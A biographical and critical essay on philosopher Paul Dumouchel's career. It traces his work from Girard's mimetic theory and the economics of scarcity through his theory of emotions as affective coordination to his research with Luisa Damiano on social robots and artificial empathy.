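# Paul Dumouchel's career, from René Girard's theory of imitation to social robots

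## Education and early work with Jean-Pierre Dupuy on René Girard's theory

Paul Dumouchel, born in Ottawa in 1951, is a Canadian philosopher who writes on violence, economics, emotions and social robots. A social robot is a physical machine built to interact with people as a partner, for example in care, therapy or teaching. Dumouchel began his career in France, working with the philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy on René Girard's theory of imitation and violence. He then taught political philosophy and the philosophy of science at the Université du Québec à Montréal. He later moved to Ritsumeikan University in Kyoto, where he began studying social robots with Luisa Damiano around 2007. He now works in Canada again.

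Dumouchel gave the fullest account of his education to Huby and Ervas in *Conversation with Paul Dumouchel* (2025), relying on his memory alone. He took an MA at the University of Aix-en-Provence, then went home to Canada and taught in a high school for a year. He says he was unhappy there and wanted to return to France. Back in France, he and Jean-Pierre Dupuy worked on political philosophy and on self-organization, the emergence of order from the interaction of many parts without a plan or a director. He was already publishing, though he did not yet have a doctorate.

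He later returned to Canada for a PhD, which he meant to write on Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century English philosopher. Then he went to a conference in Portugal on self-organization and the psychologist Jean Piaget, for which he wrote a long paper on Thomas Kuhn and Karl Popper, two philosophers with rival accounts of how science advances. When he learned that he had won a postdoctoral scholarship, he had seven months left to finish a thesis, so he expanded the conference paper. His doctorate was therefore in the philosophy of science instead of political philosophy, and he told Huby and Ervas that he has worked in both fields ever since. He did not tell them which university gave him the degree, or when, and the short CV on the University of Innsbruck's page *Paul Dumouchel* does not include his education.

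### Girard's theory

René Girard (1923–2015) was a French scholar who came to the study of religion from literary criticism. His mimetic theory (from the Greek word for imitation) holds that people learn what to desire by imitating others, which makes them rivals and leads to violence. Pardo Oláguez (2019) explains how this happens in *La economía y lo sagrado*. If one person wants a thing because another wants it, and there is only one of it, the two become rivals and will probably fight. People imitate violence as readily as desires, so each attack leads to another. Bystanders with no stake in the original dispute imitate the violence too and join in.

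Once fighting has spread through a whole community, the community may destroy itself, and Girard thought it likely that many did. Or several people may, by chance, turn on the same person, and the rest copy them. Any number of people can share an enemy, even though two people who want the same object cannot both have it. The community kills or expels the victim, and the violence stops because everybody is now on the same side.

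In Girard's explanation of religion, the survivors credit the victim with both the disorder and the sudden peace, so the victim becomes a god who is both dangerous and beneficial. They set up prohibitions and ranks that keep people from wanting the same things. When these barriers weaken, they repeat the killing as a ritual sacrifice and tell a myth in which the victim deserved it. Dupuy (2015), in *La forma de lo sagrado*, emphasizes that the verb "contain" means both to hold something back and to have it inside, and that sacrifice contains murder in both senses, since it holds murder back and is itself a murder.

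Dumouchel says he took from Girard a way of restating problems, whereas readers usually take Girard as an author of large claims about the origin of culture and accept or reject him on that basis. In the interview with Huby and Ervas, he gives the example of sacrifice. Earlier theorists saw it as a gift to the gods and asked what people hoped to get in return. Girard instead asked how a community turns its aggression onto a single victim without anybody deciding that it should, which makes sacrifice a case of self-organization. Dumouchel also finds a more abstract change of question in Girard. Most social theory starts with separate individuals and asks how they combine into a society. If people get their desires from one another, they are not separate to begin with, and the question becomes how to tell them apart.

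### *L'enfer des choses* and the scarcity argument

Girard wrote little on economics, as Dumouchel (2003) remarks in *Indifference and Envy*, and left that work to others. Dupuy and Dumouchel were among the first to take it up. Their book *L'enfer des choses: René Girard et la logique de l'économie* ("The Hell of Things"), published in Paris in 1979, contains two essays, Dupuy's "Le signe et l'envie" ("The Sign and Envy") and Dumouchel's "L'ambivalence de la rareté". Dumouchel's essay also opens his 2014 English collection, *The Ambivalence of Scarcity and Other Essays*. According to Pardo Oláguez, both men had worked closely with Ivan Illich, a critic of industrial society, and took from him a sharp contrast between modern "economic" societies, including socialist ones, and traditional societies, which Illich called vernacular.

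The essay starts from a difficulty in Girard's theory. Girard held that Christianity had destroyed the old protection against violence, because the mechanism works only while the crowd believes the victim is guilty, and the Gospels present the victim as innocent. Modern people therefore compete far more freely than their ancestors did and have no sacrifices to calm them. By the theory's logic, they should have killed one another, and Girard wrote of a "mysterious immunity" to this violence. The economist Tim Huegerich reads the scarcity essay as Dumouchel's explanation of that immunity. His review of the English edition appeared in *Bulletin 54* (2017), the newsletter of COV&R, a society of Girard scholars.

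Dumouchel restated the argument in *Scarcity, Preferences and Cooperation*, shortly before the English edition appeared. He observes that people blame scarcity for violence but also credit it with growth. They expect trouble in poor neighbourhoods and unrest when unemployment is high, yet they think want drives everyone to work and invest, and that the resulting growth is the best defence against unrest. They judge violence more leniently when it comes from real deprivation, but they also defend severe hardship when it is meant to revive an economy.

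Economists distinguish good scarcity from bad by quantity, holding that extreme scarcity breeds disorder while moderate scarcity makes people industrious. Dumouchel calls this circular. Scarcity means a stock of goods too small for everyone's needs, whatever its size, so the distinction relies on the concept it is meant to divide. This objection is not strong on its own, since many things do good at one level and harm at another. His other objection is stronger. Economists themselves say that higher production brings greater needs and more varied desires. If needs grow with output, no particular quantity of goods can mark the line between moderate and extreme scarcity. A society may then grow richer than any before it and still organize itself around the belief that there is not enough for everyone, which is roughly what happened. Dumouchel never denies that limits on resources are real,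 only that they explain this belief.

Dumouchel himself argues that scarcity arose when people gave up their obligations to one another. In traditional societies, a person has duties of support toward particular people, such as brothers, cousins, lords and vassals. While those duties hold, no one in the group is in danger of starving unless everyone is. Dumouchel cites anthropologists who studied the Nuer of East Africa and the Maori of New Zealand for this principle. He grants that the system often failed, but when it did, people blamed the relative who had not helped. A lack of goods could look like the cause only after many people had stepped back from such duties.

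People had reason to step back from these duties because a man who must feed his cousin must also fight for him. In his 2008 paper *Ethics and Economics*, Dumouchel corrects the anthropologist Marshall Sahlins on this point. Sahlins had placed solidarity inside the tribe, and war and hard bargaining outside it. Dumouchel answers that revenge also happens inside the tribe, since every obligation of solidarity is also an obligation to avenge.

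Suppose two farmers quarrel over a strip of land and one strikes the other. Where the old duties hold, the injured man's brothers have to avenge him, and the other man's brothers have to defend him. They all have in-laws and cousins with duties of their own, so soon thirty people who never cared about the strip are fighting over it. Without those duties, the brothers think the quarrel is silly and stay at home, and it ends when one farmer gets the land. But the brothers also won't help in February, when the loser runs out of grain. He will quite reasonably describe his problem as a shortage, although the village has as much grain as before and only who can claim a share of it has changed.

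On Dumouchel's account, people in the second village quarrel at least as often as those in the first, and may well quarrel more, but their fights do not spread. He calls the position of the brothers "exteriority" because they stand outside the dispute and look on. Huegerich's COV&R review explains that this detachment comes, oddly, from rivalry itself. With the old prohibitions gone, nearly everyone has a rival of their own and is too absorbed in that rivalry to attend to anyone else's. Onlookers can also see how pointless the fight is, and the fighters know this, so they hide their hostility to avoid embarrassment.

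The people harmed are those like the second farmer. Usually no one has attacked or even threatened them, and Dumouchel describes them as victims of everyone's indifference. Onlookers then tend to decide that the poor caused their own misfortune and do not deserve help, which nobody was going to give them anyway. The poor then play the same role as Girard's single victim. For Dumouchel, scarcity resembles the sacred because both protect a community from its own violence but create victims in doing so. He does not condemn indifference, however. In a passage that the COV&R reviewer quotes, he warns that until everyone has renounced violence, indifference shields each person from those who are not indifferent.

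Dumouchel says that people "instituted" scarcity, and he objects to the phrase "socially constructed", at least where it implies that beliefs came first. In his account, people first made countless separate decisions to help or not to help, and beliefs about wealth and poverty developed afterwards. Nobody intended the result. By contrast, the economist Karl Polanyi, whose argument Dumouchel recounts in the 2003 paper, held that states created modern markets on purpose, consciously destroying traditional solidarities through policies such as England's repeal of its old Poor Laws in 1834. The two accounts could both be true, since Polanyi's concerns markets and Dumouchel's concerns the conditions that made markets possible, but they assign responsibility very differently.

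Pardo Oláguez points to a contradiction in what Dumouchel wrote in 1979, which is probably the most serious difficulty. Dumouchel wrote that traditional societies had no experience of scarcity, but also that their experience of scarcity was the same as their experience of violence, which they certainly had. Pardo Oláguez offers a charitable reading, in which traditional societies knew scarcity but used the sacred to keep it from multiplying. This reading gives up most of what was new in Dumouchel's argument, because it makes the sacred and the market two solutions to one permanent problem, which is what economists already thought. And if the market is an alternative to the sacred, Dumouchel still has to show that it is violent, which Pardo Oláguez thinks he never does.

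Dumouchel's restatement, which predates the objection, already answers it in part. By then he no longer based his argument on the claim that scarcity and violence are identical. He describes an indirect, impersonal violence in which people abandon their obligations to someone and let the harm happen. That account fits the generation that abandoned its obligations, but it fits their descendants less well, because they never had those obligations to abandon. To call the descendants' indifference violent, Dumouchel would need a further argument that they owe strangers something.

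Dumouchel approached that question from the other side in his 2008 paper. If one person sells another a car and is paid for it, neither owes the other anything afterwards, whereas a gift in a traditional society would have tied their families together. Dumouchel argues that modern economics and modern ethics are both, among other things, sets of rules for dealing with people to whom one owes nothing. He thinks such exchange needs a minimum of goodwill from both parties, which each extends only as long as the other does. This view of the market is much friendlier than the title *L'enfer des choses* suggests.

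He also tried to say what economists should do differently. In his restatement, he replaces their standard agent, who has complete and settled preferences, with *homo mimeticus*, who does not know what he wants and depends on other people to find out. This dependence can also lead him to reject what others choose. If you take up golf, I may come to hate golf and play tennis, and your choice has then determined mine as much as if I had copied you. Dumouchel thinks it follows that cooperation and conflict grow together, because people quarrel most with those they work with most closely. He would rather ask how people handle the conflicts that cooperation brings than how selfish agents manage to cooperate, which is the question economists and biologists ask.

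The COV&R reviewer liked this proposal but found it too nebulous to write down in mathematics. In *Mimetic Theory*, a later article for economists, Huegerich lists what Girard's followers would have to specify: whose desire a person imitates, which of the several possible motives is behind an act, and for how long. Without these details, a theory that allows both copying and its opposite can fit nearly any choice after the fact. In his conversation with Huby and Ervas, Dumouchel answers the general charge that mimetic theory explains everything by comparing the theory to gravitation, which affects every house without explaining every feature of its construction. He says that how much imitation matters in a given case is an empirical question. That is reasonable, but nobody can settle such a question without the details Huegerich asks for.

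### CREA and the edited volumes

CREA, the Centre de Recherche en Épistémologie Appliquée (Centre for Research in Applied Epistemology) at the École Polytechnique in Paris, supported the other half of Dumouchel's work with Dupuy, on self-organization. Huby and Ervas introduce Dumouchel as its co-founder, and he tells them that he and Dupuy established it together. A biographical note printed with Dupuy's essay names Dupuy alone as the founder and gives the year as 1982. This is a guess, but Dupuy, the senior of the two, may have been the official founder while Dumouchel did part of the work.

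In 1983 the two edited *L'auto-organisation: De la physique au politique*, whose subtitle, "from physics to politics", suggests how widely they hoped to apply the concept. Dupuy illustrates it in his later essay with a crowd in panic. Everybody runs where the others seem to be running, and a common direction emerges that no one chose. Each person then feels that direction as an outside force, although it consists only of what they are all doing. In Girard's theory, a mob converges on its victim in the same way. Scarcity, as Dumouchel understands it, also has this form, since people experience it as a fact of nature even though it is the sum of their own withdrawals.

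Dumouchel was the sole editor of *Violence et vérité: Autour de René Girard* (1985), a volume on Girard published in English as *Violence and Truth* in 1988. A reviewer in the bulletin of COV&R (1996) supposed that members of the society would still know him best for that volume and for *L'enfer des choses*.

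## Montreal: philosophy of science, Hobbes and a theory of emotions

Dumouchel had joined the philosophy department of the Université du Québec à Montréal (UQAM) by 1992, when he gave it as his affiliation in an article. According to the University of Innsbruck CV, he was a full professor in 2003. He probably left within the next four years, since the National Institute of Informatics' *DUMOUCHEL Paul* page, part of a Japanese database of research grants, lists him as a professor at Ritsumeikan from 2007.

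The bulletin of the Société de philosophie du Québec (1999) lists Dumouchel as the society's vice-president. He then became president of the Canadian Philosophical Association, probably for 2002–03. The association's *CPA Presidents* page lists him under 2002, and its *Presidential Addresses* page dates his address to 2003.

### Popper and Hobbes

In the philosophy of science, Dumouchel kept working on Karl Popper, one of the two subjects of his thesis. Popper held that knowledge grows by a kind of natural selection, and that an amoeba and Einstein use the same method. An animal is born with expectations about its surroundings and dies if they are badly wrong. Scientists put their expectations into words, so they can discard a wrong theory instead of dying because of it.

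Dumouchel (1992), in *Une théorie darwinienne de la connaissance* ("A Darwinian Theory of Knowledge"), objected that natural selection works on what animals do, whatever they believe. An animal that hears a noise in the undergrowth and runs will survive whether it believes the noise is a lion, a leopard or a panther, though at most one of these beliefs is true. He thought the problem grew worse as animals evolved, because they could make many more guesses about a situation but still had few ways to respond to it.

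This works well against the idea that survival guarantees true beliefs, but less well against the more modest idea that survival favours beliefs that are roughly right. All three beliefs get the important part right, which is that there is something with teeth in the bushes.

Language makes matters worse, because a false theory can survive after everyone who held it has died. Dumouchel concluded that refuted theories disappear only if an institution discards them and publicly records that they were refuted. Popper had described how scientists ought to do this, but not how an institution like science came to exist. Dumouchel argued that a Darwinian account of science is only a slogan until someone explains how that happened.

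Dumouchel's interest in Thomas Hobbes came from Girard. He told Huby and Ervas that Girard had convinced him that violence is a fundamental problem of human societies, and that Hobbes was one of the few philosophers who had really faced it. He complained that other political philosophers deal with violence at the outset, for instance with a social contract, and then leave it to criminologists and students of international relations. In *Hobbes & Secularization* (1995), he argued that Hobbes first fully understood religion as a political problem in *Leviathan* (1651), although he had already devoted a third of *De Cive* to religion nine years earlier.

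### *Émotions* and affective coordination

Hobbes also gave Dumouchel the starting point for his main book of these years, *Émotions: essai sur le corps et le social* ("Emotions: An Essay on the Body and the Social"). The Innsbruck CV dates it to 1999 and the interview with Huby and Ervas to 1995. The earlier date is right, because Mark Anspach reviewed the book in the COV&R bulletin of October 1996. The 1999 *Émotions*, published in the same series, is probably a reissue. Luisa Damiano, who later studied robots with Dumouchel, translated the book into Italian in 2008.

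Most people think of an emotion as a temporary state inside one person, with a blush or a raised voice only an outward sign of it. Anspach explains that Dumouchel traces this view to Descartes, who thought the passions came from agitation inside the body. Hobbes, writing at about the same time, thought that nobody could identify a passion without judging how people stand toward one another. When a man takes revenge, for example, those who approve see righteous indignation and those who disapprove see cruelty.

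Dumouchel applies this even to the person who has the emotion. A woman may feel something intensely and still not know whether it is fear or remorse. To find out, she has to consider whether someone is threatening her or she has wronged someone, since examining her churning stomach more closely won't help.

In Dumouchel's account, a person's posture, gestures and tone of voice constantly show how they are disposed to act, mostly without their knowing it. Other people respond, also mostly without noticing, and their responses change the person's expression in turn. This process goes on both inside and between people, and has no clear beginning or end. Dumouchel calls this mutual adjustment of people's dispositions toward one another "affective coordination". He suggests that it evolved as a system of communication, like the chatter of dolphins.

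As Anspach points out, the book criticizes a picture of the mind that philosophers and cognitive scientists borrowed from economics, in which each person's desires are already in place before they deal with others. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on other people's choices, usually assumes that players know what they want. Damiano and Dumouchel (2020), in *Emotions in Relation*, object that its models of coordination leave out the question "who do you want to play with?" Two people with every reason to start a business together may find that they can't stand each other, and two people who get on well often find a business to start. Damiano and Dumouchel think that humans depend on one another so heavily that their material situation leaves much of what they want undecided, and that they have to settle the rest between them before they can cooperate or compete.

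In the interview with Huby and Ervas, Dumouchel gives the example of liking someone. When two people are getting to know each other, whether each likes the other depends partly on whether the liking is returned. Neither has an answer to start from, so Dumouchel calls the question undecidable. They settle it only by reacting to each other until their attitudes stop changing.

For example, suppose two new colleagues each like people who seem to like them and dislike people who don't. They can end up liking or disliking each other, and nothing in either one's character decides which, though a tired look on the first morning might.

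Suppose each of them likes people who hold back and dislikes people who are keen. Mutual liking can't last, because each would find the other too keen, and neither can mutual dislike, because each would find the other's reserve attractive. The only stable result is that one likes the other and isn't liked in return. Which one that is depends on how their first few meetings went, so two people with the same temperament can end up with opposite feelings. If one colleague follows the first rule and the other follows the second, their feelings never settle.

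On Dumouchel's account, people have something definite to call "liking" or "anger" only when an exchange settles. They take these labels from their society, and other societies classify emotions differently. The other person's response helps to determine which label fits. For example, a man who comes home upset, which could mean angry or sad, may find out which it was when his wife apologises or puts an arm around him.

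An exchange can produce an emotion without settling, however. In *Émotions*, Dumouchel treats emotions as the moments of affective coordination that stand out. A settled exchange is one example. Damiano and Dumouchel also mention a sudden reversal and a long failure to work out what the other person intends, so even the colleagues who never settle would have an emotion. It follows that expression comes before emotion, the reverse of the usual order. The theory also changes what counts as sincerity, because a show of friendliness is sincere if the person goes on acting as a friend, whatever was happening inside him at the time.

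Dumouchel departs from Girard on this point. Imitation makes people more alike, as when anger produces anger, but affective coordination can leave them with different feelings, as when anger produces fear or one person likes another who does not like him. Anspach notes that Girard appears mostly in the footnotes of *Émotions*, and suggests that the book shows how mimetic theory could rest on a more general psychology.

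Huegerich complained that mimetic theory can fit nearly any choice if it allows both copying and the opposite. Dumouchel's more general theory risks the same problem. If anger can produce anger in one person and fear in another, he needs to specify when to expect each, or his theory will fit nearly any exchange. According to Anspach, Dumouchel illustrates the theory with examples from classic literature and everyday life. Such examples can show that people do settle their feelings in this way, but not how often or by which rules.

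### Rival theories and private emotions

Many psychologists believe that evolution gave humans a few basic emotions, such as fear and anger, each with its own automatic bodily changes and expressions. Damiano and Dumouchel reply that researchers have never agreed on a list. They blame the disagreement on researchers' trust in the everyday word "emotion", which they think is no better a guide to psychology than everyday ideas about motion are to physics. This is not a strong argument, since researchers can disagree about whether contempt belongs on the list and still be right about fear. A hiker who meets a bear seems to be afraid well before the two have worked out how to act toward each other.

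Dumouchel argued in more detail against another rival theory, that emotions are perceptions. Christine Tappolet, a philosopher at the Université de Montréal, had argued in a 2000 book that people perceive values through emotions much as they perceive colours through sight. Fear presents something as dangerous, and admiration presents someone as admirable. Like sight, an emotion can be accurate or mistaken, and Tappolet thought it could therefore justify a belief about what is good or bad.

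In *Émotion et perception*, Dumouchel (2002) objected to comparing emotions with the perception of colour. Colours vary along a spectrum, but danger, generosity and cruelty are not different amounts of one thing, so the comparison might explain how strong a fear should be but not why fear is the right response. People also feel a misfortune more when it strikes their own child than when it strikes a stranger, so if emotions are perceptions, nearly everyone must be making the same mistake. In vision, by contrast, a regular departure from the incoming light can be useful, as when the nervous system keeps an object's apparent colour steady while the lighting changes.

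His best example is a convinced utilitarian, a woman who believes in doing the most good overall. She can save only one of two children, and she saves a brilliant classmate of her son's and lets her son, who is a bit dim, die. Even if her emotions exactly matched the values at stake, most people would think something was wrong with them. Dumouchel concludes that calling an emotion appropriate is itself a value judgement. If only appropriate emotions can justify such judgements, this one needs another appropriate emotion to justify it, and so on without end.

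Tappolet (2002) answered him in the same issue of the journal, in *Les émotions et leurs conditions d'adéquation*. She argued that an emotion can simply be correct even though a fact about value makes it so, just as a mathematical statement is true in the ordinary sense even though a mathematical fact makes it true. People may also trust their emotions, as they trust their eyes, until they have a reason not to, which seems to stop the regress.

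Her reply about partiality is less convincing. She argues that people can correct for their stronger feelings about those close to them, just as they learn to correct for distant mountains looking blue. But hardly anyone thinks that a mother who feels more for her own son has something like an optical illusion. Dumouchel does not bring affective coordination into his critique, so the critique does little to support his own theory directly. The example of the mother fits that theory, though, because people are shocked by how little her tie to her son counted.

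Dumouchel also objected that people can feel emotions about the past but cannot see it. A man may learn years later how a friend died, for example, and feel grief and horror. Tappolet replies that emotions, unlike sight, rest on beliefs and memories, which can be about the past. But the example is also a problem for Dumouchel, because the man can feel this grief alone at night, with nobody to coordinate with.

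In Anspach's summary of *Émotions*, Dumouchel answers that an emotion can be social even when something other than a person sets it off, such as a broken Coke machine or a sunny day. Emotions are social because people express them in ways that others respond to, and because their meaning depends on a person's past relations as well as on who is present. Dumouchel ends the book by arguing that his theory covers even the pleasure of listening to music alone in one's room.

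Damiano and Dumouchel compare being sad with being taller than someone. John can be taller only in relation to someone else, but he is still taller than Louise after she has gone home. They argue that sadness can likewise depend on a person's relations with others even when nobody else caused it or is its object.

This helps with grief and shame, but it also gives their opponents an argument. John is taller than Louise because each has a certain height, which each would still have alone on an island. A defender of private emotions can say that feelings are like heights, and that relations between people follow from them. Dumouchel has to answer that people have nothing so definite inside them before they respond to one another. That is plausible for liking, but much less so for the hiker's fear.

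Hidden emotions are even harder for Dumouchel's theory to explain. Suppose an employee is furious with her manager for years and never shows it. He thinks she is content and treats her well, so their exchange has settled into something like goodwill. Dumouchel can reply that people rarely hide an emotion completely, because expression is involuntary and gives them away, but some people are very good at hiding what they feel.

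Dumouchel has a better reply. He never denied that the employee feels something, but he denies that the feeling alone makes her emotion anger rather than hurt or fear. To know that it is anger, one also has to know that the manager took the credit for her work. Philosophers who treat emotions as judgements, such as Martha Nussbaum, could agree, but they would add that it is anger because she judges that the manager wronged her, and she can keep that judgement to herself as easily as the feeling. Her case is a good reason to think Dumouchel went too far when he told Huby and Ervas that emotions "as commonly defined, don't truly exist".

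## Kyoto: Luisa Damiano, robot laboratories and Living with Robots

At Ritsumeikan, Dumouchel taught political philosophy and the philosophy of science in the Graduate School of Core Ethics and Frontier Sciences. The National Institute of Informatics lists him there in every fiscal year from 2007 to 2018, but it takes these dates from his research grants, so he may have arrived earlier and left later. He still gave the school as his affiliation in a paper published in 2020.

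While in Kyoto, Dumouchel kept writing about politics, and from 2007 to 2010 he led a research project on multiculturalism and social justice. In August 2008 the Fondazione Giannino Bassetti, an Italian foundation concerned with innovation, announced that he was finishing a book called *Violence et politique*. This was probably the book published in 2011 as *Le sacrifice inutile* and in English in 2015 as *The Barren Sacrifice: An Essay on Political Violence*. In it he asks why states, which exist to protect their citizens from violence, have so often massacred them. He answers that a state keeps the peace among its citizens by turning their violence on enemies, and that if it finds no enemies abroad it may look for them at home. He and Reiko Gotoh, an economist at the same graduate school, edited *Against Injustice* (2009), on the economist Amartya Sen, and *Social Bonds as Freedom* (2015).

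### Artificial empathy

Dumouchel told Huby and Ervas that he came to robots through his work on emotions and a rule about grants. Luisa Damiano, who had written her doctorate on the epistemology of complex systems, applied to work with him on empathy. According to the Fondazione Giannino Bassetti (2008), she had been in Kyoto since 2007 as a fellow of the Japan Society for the Promotion of Science. Postdoctoral researchers in Japan could then apply for large government grants if their professor officially managed the project, but the topic had to differ a little from the one they had come to study. Dumouchel had just discovered that engineers were building robot faces that imitated human expressions. He and Damiano made up the term "artificial empathy", which they thought might appeal to the government, and it did.

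They gave a more scholarly reason at the time. In the research diary they started on the Fondazione Giannino Bassetti website in August 2008, they say the robot work grew out of Damiano's empathy project and that being in Japan partly suggested it. The diary doesn't mention a second grant, but a profile of Damiano from the Italian university IULM, *damiano luisa*, lists empathy and artificial empathy as separate projects, which fits what Dumouchel remembers.

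Damiano and Dumouchel use the term "artificial empathy" for research on robots that interact with people through emotional exchange, rather than for something inside a robot. Dumouchel doubts that even human empathy is a separate state of mind. A father who feels for his daughter will probably be furious with anyone who hurts her, so his empathy comes with anger. Dumouchel says a robot can imitate the sympathy but doesn't get angry with anybody.

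For nearly two years, Dumouchel and Damiano visited Japanese robot laboratories almost every month. They brought a list of questions, which the Fondazione Giannino Bassetti's *What are the nature and functions of artificial agents?* (2008) reproduces. They asked what the designers wanted people to feel, whether a robot had to behave like a human to produce that feeling, whether it mattered if a hidden person was controlling the robot, and which theories of emotion the designers relied on.

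The robots often failed. Dumouchel recalls researchers explaining in the middle of a test that a machine "doesn't want to work today", and he learned that even a fairly reliable prototype could take years to develop. He thinks people who only read articles about social robots get a very different impression.

Dumouchel was more interested in what the engineers believed about emotions. They wanted people to form some emotional relationship with their robots, and to justify the work they cited psychologists who treat an emotion as an inner state. Yet most of the robots had nothing like an animal's inner states. Those that worked did so by reacting to people and getting reactions back. He told the engineers that the theories they cited didn't fit their robots. They didn't much mind, since they had cited the theories mainly because they felt they ought to cite something well established.

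"At odds" is probably too strong, because an engineer can believe that a patient's joy is an inner state and still build a machine without inner states to bring it about, as people have long done with films and music. But the engineers' indifference shows that they could build a robot people respond to without first settling what an emotion is, and this became the book's starting point.

### Substitutes and the changed question

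Dumouchel and Damiano published *Vivre avec les robots* in 2016, and Malcolm DeBevoise's English translation appeared as *Living with Robots* (2017). The first chapter introduces the "substitute", a social robot that stands in for a person in a role without being a copy of one. The philosopher Craig DeLancey (2018), in a review also titled *Living with Robots*, lists what a substitute needs. It must be able to do more than one specific job, act with some autonomy, and be "present", meaning that people notice it and deal with it, as they don't with a toaster. It also needs some authority, since a robot that coaches a stroke patient is no use if she ignores its request for ten more repetitions.

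Dumouchel told Huby and Ervas that some patients respond better to a robot trainer than to a human one, and he sees no practical reason to build a perfect human double. Trying to build one could also put people off. In 1970 the roboticist Masahiro Mori conjectured that people like robots more as they look more human, but suddenly find them creepy when the likeness is nearly perfect. Dumouchel and Damiano put this down to a mismatch between a very human appearance and less human movements. People respond much better to a machine that looks nothing like a person but moves in time with them.

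If a robot doesn't have to be a copy, it may not matter whether it has emotions of its own. Damiano and Dumouchel make this point most clearly in their 2020 paper. Asking "Can robots have emotions?" assumes that an emotion is a private thing that someone has, and in that sense they think the answer is probably no. They would rather ask whether robots can coordinate affectively with humans, meaning that robot and person adjust their dispositions by responding to each other's expressions. Researchers can investigate this experimentally, one robot at a time.

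Some engineers were already taking this approach, using what they call the affective loop. For example, a woman smiles at a robot, which detects the smile and tilts its head. She laughs and leans closer, and the robot reacts to that. The engineers judge the robot by whether it keeps her involved. Many give it an emotional system that only loosely imitates an animal's, or one they invented.

Damiano and Dumouchel then ask how well such a robot models emotion. They compare its behaviour, and the workings that produce it, with those of a person or animal. If emotions are inner states, today's robots imitate some of the behaviour and almost none of the workings. But if emotions arise from an exchange of expressions, engineers have to reproduce that exchange, and some robots already manage part of it.

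The verdict therefore depends on which theory of emotion one starts with, as the paper acknowledges, so a successful robot can't show that Dumouchel's theory is right. It is also unclear how many robots really coordinate with anyone. Coordination is supposed to change both parties, but Damiano and Dumouchel write that these exchanges change the user's dispositions and only "sometimes" the robot's. When the robot's dispositions stay the same, it seems more accurate to say that the robot affects the user, as a sad song might.

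Dumouchel told Huby and Ervas that military robots shaped the conclusion of *Living with Robots*, a book about empathy. He considered them social robots because war is a fundamental activity of human societies. That reasoning would also make a welding robot social, since people build cars together, and an armed drone is hardly a partner to the people it kills. A better reason to include the drone is that it takes over a soldier's role, so somebody has to decide how much of the soldier's authority it gets. That question also connects military robots to Dumouchel's work on political violence.

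### Synthetic ethics

Many critics think that social robots are a fraud. The best known is Sherry Turkle, who has studied how children and old people become attached to them. Damiano and Dumouchel (2018), in *Anthropomorphism in Human–Robot Co-evolution*, quote her remark that "simulated love is never love" and her conclusion that people should keep such machines out of their relationships. The paper records who wrote each part, and Dumouchel wrote most of the reply to Turkle.

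Dumouchel denies that people who treat a machine as if it had a mind must believe something false. Suppose a friend lends you his jigsaw and warns you that it is "a bit temperamental". He is advising you to go gently and trusting you to work out how. He doesn't think the saw has moods. The researchers who said their robot didn't want to work that day were talking in much the same way. Dumouchel thinks people start to do this when a thing no longer just does its job and they have to adjust to it, as they would to another person.

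This is convincing about jigsaws, but Turkle worries about the child who thinks the robot loves her. Dumouchel concedes that treating things as agents often leads people to form beliefs about those things' minds, and that these beliefs may be false. He shows that a social robot need not deceive anyone, which is enough to defeat the case for a total ban, but he doesn't show that deception is rare.

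He also objects that Turkle's position gives no way to distinguish good robots from bad ones. For example, one robot helps autistic children practise social skills, and another is a sex robot with a setting for rape. If social robots are objectionable because they fake things, both of these are objectionable, and the maker of the sex robot can even argue that a fake rape hurts nobody. Dumouchel thinks the important difference is that one robot helps vulnerable children while the other makes rape seem banal. He adds that engineers will keep building social robots anyway, and condemning all such robots gives engineers no advice on how to build better ones.

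Instead of a ban, the book proposes "synthetic ethics", named after the synthetic method in robotics, in which researchers try to understand something by building it. Philosophers would join a project at the design stage, watch how people behave with the robot, and use what they see to work out rules for that kind of robot. Damiano and Dumouchel compare this to Aristotle's prudence, which involves paying close attention to what is new. They also expect to learn about people. *Artificial Empathy*, a summary of the book, argues that every social robot is built on guesses about how humans deal with one another, so putting one in a nursing home tests those guesses. The robot also changes the people it is used to study.

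Observation can't settle every question, though. Suppose researchers find that the residents of a nursing home talk to a robot for an hour a day and to each other for ten minutes less than before. Someone still has to decide whether that is a good trade, because the measurements can't show it. Damiano and Dumouchel do have a sensible standard for such cases, that robots should strengthen the ties between people, but they held it before they had observed any robots.

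### Paro and pure sociality

Paro is a robot in the shape of a baby seal. Its inventor, Takanori Shibata, began the project in 1993 and presented it at a workshop that Damiano and Dumouchel helped to organize at Ritsumeikan. The workshop took place on 24 January 2009, according to the Fondazione Giannino Bassetti's index page, *Artificial Empathy*. Its workshop report, *The mechanization of Empathy in Health Care* (2009), describes a furry object that weighs about as much as a human baby and keeps itself warm. It moves its head and tail when someone handles it, and it responds to its name. When the battery runs down, it seems to fall asleep, and the carer recharges it through a plug shaped like a baby's dummy.

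Shibata meant Paro to replace pet therapy in places where animals are unhygienic or unsafe. Dumouchel adds that twenty people who all want to look after one dog will overwhelm it. Shibata told the workshop that Paro relieved loneliness and depression, improved the social skills of people with Alzheimer's disease, and had sometimes replaced medication. He was describing his own invention, and the report gives no figures. He also said that Paro helped autistic children, but Dumouchel told Huby and Ervas in 2025 that people don't use it for that. Practice may have changed, or one of the two men may be mistaken.

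Dumouchel's reservation about Paro is that it has no world, which is a separate matter from fakery. A dog has interests of its own, such as watching a fly or fetching a stick, so a person and a dog usually have something besides each other to attend to. Paro has no such interests, so the person who strokes it relates only to the robot. Dumouchel calls this "pure sociality".

Dumouchel draws on Girard to explain the danger of such a relation. As a rivalry grows, the rivals can lose sight of the thing they both wanted and focus only on each other. Violence is the extreme case, in which a man is so obsessed with his enemy that he forgets everything else. Dumouchel concludes that a social robot should have an objective that it and the person can work towards together. He contrasts Paro, which he says is close to being a glorified teddy bear, with Kaspar, a robot that has specific goals and that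 therapists use to train autistic children.

The comparison with Girard's rivals is limited. Rivals become obsessed by provoking each other, but Paro isn't obsessed with anyone and can't escalate anything. The bond also isn't always pure. According to the workshop report, Paro's greatest benefit was to improve patients' relations with their therapists. In those cases Paro was itself the third thing between the patient and the therapist, like the stick between a man and his dog. Dumouchel's worry applies better to someone who sits alone with Paro all afternoon.

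His worry fits his theory of emotions. If people settle whom they want to play with through affective coordination, Paro can signal willingness to play but can't play any games with them.

### The reviews

Harvard University Press quotes mostly favourable reviews on its page for the book. The newspaper *Le Temps* found the book "remarkably profound and intelligent", though it granted that a reader might doubt whether robots could ever make sense of human feelings. Bianchini and Datteri (2020), in *Paul Dumouchel e Luisa Damiano, Vivere con i robot*, praised the clarity of the Italian edition but thought it left open questions about what emotions in a robot would be and how to study them experimentally.

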